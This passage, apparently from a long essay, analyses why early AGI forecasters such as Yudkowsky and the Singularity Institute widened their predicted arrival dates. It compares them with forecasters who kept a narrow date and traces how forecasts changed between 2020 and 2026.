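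The interview is the clearest link on record between the doubt about hardware and the wide range of dates, but he gave it late, after the institute changed its name in 2013. In December 2002 he still spoke of Moore's law as a ticking clock, so his distrust of the trend may have grown gradually after the plan collapsed.

Muehlhauser reached a similar view by different reasoning. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), he gave very little weight to forecasts based on hardware, partly because most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. He noticed that whenever such forecasts allowed for the difficulty of software, the forecaster seemed to be relying on intuition.

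Muehlhauser's experience with other forecasters weakens any explanation based on people's stated reasons. He sometimes persuaded a forecaster to change one part of an argument, such as what past failures showed, but the person's overall estimate rarely moved. This suggested to him that the estimate had never depended on the argument, and he suspected the same of his own forecasts. Yudkowsky's move from 2025 to 2008 also appears not to have depended on the reasons he gave. The written record can therefore show that a doubt came before a change and was consistent with it, but not that the doubt caused it.

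### What Yudkowsky stayed sure of

The effect of calibration research is harder to separate from the effect of the plan's failure, because Yudkowsky encountered both in 2002. According to a remark in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Emil Gilliam sent him *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a standard collection of papers on errors of judgement, that year. Yudkowsky could have read it before or after he lost faith in his designs.

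In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky excuses his younger self for giving only a single year in 1999, saying that almost nobody then put probability distributions on forecasts. This is too generous, because he gave a 95% range for nanotechnology in January 2000, and Hanson had been writing about bets on scientific questions since 1990.

A better test is whether he also became less sure of other things. He should have widened many of his forecasts if he had absorbed the research on overconfidence, but only his forecast of when AI would arrive if he had just noticed that software can't be scheduled.

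Several of Garfinkel's examples are relevant here because they come from after 2002. In the debate with Hanson that began in 2008, Yudkowsky pictured a small team having a few deep insights, going down to a basement and producing an AI that could reprogram itself. When Hanson pressed him on how much the economy might then grow, he expected "two to six orders of magnitude" of improvement between a critical point and nanotechnology. But he gave no date for the critical point, saying only that it would take "some number of years" to reach.

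Yudkowsky was also fairly confident about the danger. He recalled putting the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he thought it close to certain. Garfinkel thought the arguments of the early 2010s had too many gaps to support a figure like 50%. Whoever is right, Yudkowsky's stated uncertainty about timing did not extend to the rest of his views. This fits better with the uncertainty coming from a specific argument about software than from a general habit of caution.

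Yudkowsky replies that good judgement means being sure of some things and unsure of others. In the 2021 dialogue he is confident that AI will come eventually and that it could run on less computing power than a brain uses, and he says people learn from experience which kinds of guess tend to go wrong. This is a fair defence of the pattern, but in making it he concedes that the pattern exists, and so that calibration research alone was not enough to produce wide uncertainty about the date.

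In the same passage he mocks the idea that widening a forecast repairs it. He is glad that his younger self was "plainly and simply wrong", because that led him to notice the mistake. The alternative, he says, was respectable, wide distributions "centered on the same medians produced by the same basically bad thought processes". He is therefore unlikely to have widened his own range just because psychologists recommend it.

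In his post, Garfinkel argued against trusting Yudkowsky's estimates of risk more than other researchers', and acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked. The examples can show that Yudkowsky stayed confident about some things after 2002, but not how often he was right.

One reader objected that Yudkowsky was barely out of his teens when he made the earliest forecasts and had since disowned them. The 2001 prediction that AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020 also came with a caveat, which this reader quoted: "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The reader thought the prediction sounded more like a 70% range than a 90% one. Another reader argued that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who works on a new subject, and that cautious people look better mainly because they make fewer large claims.

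Garfinkel later conceded that the post hadn't done enough to support its conclusion about whom to trust. But he stood by the example of nanotechnology, and he had a good answer to the excuse of youth. Plenty of twenty-year-olds hold foolish opinions, he wrote, but very few found an organization and devote years of work to a belief that a new technology is about to kill everyone.

Garfinkel noticed that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early errors, he mostly explained why he had taken so long to worry about the dangers of AI, without explaining why his dates had been wrong. The 2021 passage partly explains the wrong dates, but it came fifteen years after he rejected the range, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking at the time.

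### Did they want to look respectable?

In a footnote, Garfinkel suggests a motive unrelated to evidence, which is that listeners often take strange and extreme claims more seriously from someone who expresses a lot of uncertainty. If this drove the change, we would expect the people the institute wanted to impress to have asked for wide ranges, and its members' private forecasts to have been narrower than their public ones.

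The institute had a reason to distinguish itself from Kurzweil. Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. Yudkowsky remembers Kurzweil spending millions of dollars to promote graphs of Moore's law at a time when a small organization might have had a hundred thousand dollars a year.

But not all the differences from Kurzweil that Yudkowsky listed for Horgan would have made him more respectable. One was his view that AI would not turn out well by default, which is more alarming than anything in Kurzweil's forecasts. He also had a reason for objecting to the graphs, since he thought smarter-than-human AI would break any trend used to predict it. Rivalry may have made him state the disagreement more often and more sharply, but it probably didn't cause it.

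Outside pressure from GiveWell, a group that recommends charities to donors, is better documented. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) wrote that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors to do good. The following May, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky spoke about the institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported its work. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) cover the institute's papers and tools, its technical credentials and whether it should be producing something it could sell, but Karnofsky does not ask when AI would arrive.

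His most relevant question was whether the work came too early. He compared it to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn accepted that there was an "unknown gap" between the present and the time when anyone might need the work, but thought doing nothing was much worse. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever people ended up building.

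These criticisms gave the institute no reason to widen its range of dates. If anything, a charity told that its work is premature has a reason to say that AI is coming soon. The institute instead said it couldn't be confident that AI would arrive within thirty years, which made Karnofsky's objection harder to answer.

The timing is also wrong, because Yudkowsky had rejected his old range four years before GiveWell's post. When Karnofsky published a long critique in May 2012, Muehlhauser agreed with the complaints about the institute's past competence. His agreement shows that the institute's leaders cared what GiveWell thought. That concern may have encouraged the careful tone of 2013, but it can't have started the change.

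Academic publishing began early enough to have contributed to the change. Yudkowsky wrote his 2006 chapters for a scholarly book, and the statements of 2012 and 2014 also appeared in books for academic readers. An editor would probably have questioned a chapter that promised AI in 2008. But he could have avoided that objection by leaving his old dates out. Instead, he printed one and ridiculed it, and he sent the draft to the email lists where his old friends would see it.

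The private forecasts are the best evidence for the credibility explanation, but they support it only weakly. Yudkowsky removed his median of 2035 from the 2013 paper after a reader took it to be precise, so how readers might react did affect whether he printed a year. But neither he nor Shulman was publishing a wide forecast while privately holding a narrow one. Yudkowsky had called the range around 2035 very broad, and Shulman's median was far later.

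By 2015 Muehlhauser had left the institute and was writing for Open Philanthropy, which makes grants and doesn't have to raise money. If he had been vague in 2013 to please donors, he could now have been more definite. Instead he gave a 70% chance that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away, and said that on another day he might have answered 15 to 90. He could have kept the habit from his old job, and a funder also wants to look sensible, but the need to raise money can't explain why this range stayed so wide.

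### New people at the institute

The institute's statements changed partly because new people were writing them. Salamon, Shulman and Muehlhauser helped write its main statements from 2010 to 2013, and none of them had set the targets of 2000 and 2001. But new authors can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's own statements also changed.

Disagreements within the institute help to explain why its range was so wide. Suppose that in 2013 Yudkowsky had been sure of 2035 to within ten years and Shulman equally sure of 2080. A statement that both could sign would have had to cover 2025 to 2090, although each man's range spanned only twenty years. An organization's public forecast can therefore widen when it starts to speak for several people who disagree, even if none of them has become less certain.

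The newcomers also had less need to name a date. One person who later joined the staff remembered that they usually summarized the institute's position by saying that the risk was high because making AI safe would probably take decades, not because AI was about to arrive. That argument works for a wide range of arrival dates.

The same person guessed that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky would have given later dates than most effective altruists who worried about AI. This seems to conflict with the written record, in which Yudkowsky called Shulman's median "enormously optimistic" for putting AI so late. Both could be true if Shulman's median was unusually late, but written exchanges from the time deserve more weight than later memories.

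### Those who kept a date

Several people in or near the circle lived through the same years but did not widen their forecasts. Comparing them with Yudkowsky and Bostrom helps show which causes mattered.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045, and he repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel. In 2001 he had expected a thousand-dollar computer to match the brain by 2023. The gap between 2023 and 2029 suggests that he allowed about six years for software to catch up with hardware, far less than Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser thought anyone could justify.

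Vinge also still trusted the hardware in 2010. He wrote in the notes for his talk that computers had reached 10^15 operations per second and still seemed to be on the course Moravec had charted. He also still counted several routes to superhuman intelligence, and he thought this variety was one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity would happen. A stall on one route would therefore have weakened his forecast less than it would have weakened Yudkowsky's, which had relied on one design.

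Ben Goertzel is the closest comparison, because the Singularity Institute paid for some of the work on his project. Goertzel thought it reasonably likely that his design, OpenCogPrime, could lead to human-level AI within three to ten years with enough money. He wrote that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that with luck $1.5 million a year might achieve amazing results in three years. He admitted that he had no proof the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the time estimate.

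Goertzel's estimate of 3 to 10 years sounds very like Yudkowsky's in 2001, including the price. The two worked for the same organization, depended on some of the same donors and had read many of the same arguments. The obvious difference is that Goertzel still believed in his design. He was more attached to the design than to the date. He said he would consider the work about equally worthwhile if his estimate were wrong by a factor of five, which would make it 15 to 50 years, but that a factor of ten would make him hesitate.

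Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008, shows that a person can use probabilities and still give a fairly narrow forecast. On 31 December 2011 Legg announced that he was once again leaving his prediction unchanged. It was a log-normal curve with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028, assuming no nuclear war or similar disruption. If the curve starts from the date of the post, the peak is about 13 years away and the mean 16. For a log-normal curve,

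mean ÷ peak = e^(1.5σ²), so 16 ÷ 13 gives σ ≈ 0.37

and the 10%, 50% and 90% dates are about 2021, 2027 and 2036. When Kruel asked him for the same three dates in an interview, Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. The medians agree, but the range he gave directly is twice as wide as the one his curve implies, so even a careful forecaster may not have a settled width in mind.

Legg also made a shorter-term prediction that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, sound, movement and language. Readers later suggested that DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, fitted the description, which would make the prediction about three years early. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that his median has hardly moved since 2011. By "minimal AGI" he means an artificial agent that can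 do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and he expects a fuller version three to six years later.

His forecast has aged far better than Yudkowsky's forecast of 2008. This shows that the evidence available at the time did not require every informed person to adopt a range of a hundred years. It doesn't prove that the wide ranges were a mistake. The published predictions of the time were scattered over a century, so a few were bound to look good by 2026, and nobody in 2011 could easily have known which.

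The four men who kept their dates all had something to base them on. Kurzweil and Vinge had a hardware trend they trusted, Goertzel had a design, and Legg had a company that was trying to build general AI. By 2006 Yudkowsky had neither a trend nor a design that he thought was ready. Bostrom still took the trend seriously, but had only ever offered a guess about the software. A poll at a conference for builders of general AI in August 2011 also fits this explanation. *Timeline of AI timelines* reports that nearly half of its 60 respondents expected general AI before 2030, at a time when the institute was refusing to give a date.

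Six people are too few to settle the matter, and cause may run in the other direction. People who expect AI soon are more likely to start a company to build it, so Legg's date may have led him to his job rather than the reverse. Yudkowsky's case is more informative than the others because he changed his mind about his design. He had a near date while he believed in it, and is not known to have set another after he stopped believing in it.

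### What happened when better evidence arrived

If the wide ranges of 2010 to 2014 reflected real ignorance, they should have narrowed once AI began to improve quickly, whereas forecasters who gave wide ranges mainly to sound careful would have had less reason to change them.

Forecasts were still wide around 2020 among people who gave numbers and had money to spend. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated in a report for Open Philanthropy that AI with transformative effects had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2021 Karnofsky, who ten years earlier had wondered whether the institute was working too soon, gave similar estimates of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

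According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Metaculus forecast for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The expected wait shrank from 28 years to 15 and then to 10. It would have stayed the same if AI were always thirty years away, as Charles Platt joked, or if forecasters simply picked a comfortable distance. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reported that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. Most of the dates under discussion by then ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and later dates came mainly from people who expected current methods to fail.

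This looks like forecasters responding to evidence, and perhaps partly to each other. It also vindicates part of what Muehlhauser said in 2013, since people who had been confident of slow progress were wrong as often as he might have feared. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year.

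Unlike the others, Yudkowsky did not go back to naming a date. In 2025 he and Soares described the arrival of dangerous AI as an easy call and its date as a hard one. They compared the problem to that of Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could foresee the bomb, but he could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

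Their position is consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, when he thought forecasts would probably not narrow until AI was very close, perhaps two years away, and might not narrow even then. But we can learn little from his refusal to name a date about how he read the progress of the years between, because he gave no forecast that could change with the evidence, as one might move from 2049 to 2033. The closest he came to naming a date was a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which he gave even odds on 2030, though Astral Codex Ten notes that he wasn't entirely serious.

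Not everyone has returned to predicting near dates. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and Forethought has argued for keeping broad distributions while the experts disagree. These views conflict less with the nearer dates than they seem to. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone gives a 70% chance that current methods will lead to human-level AI, with arrival equally likely in each year from 2027 to 2045. If those methods fail, the person expects about a 1% chance of success each year, as with old mathematical conjectures. The combined probability of human-level AI then reaches 10% in 2029, 50% in 2039 and 90% in 2136.
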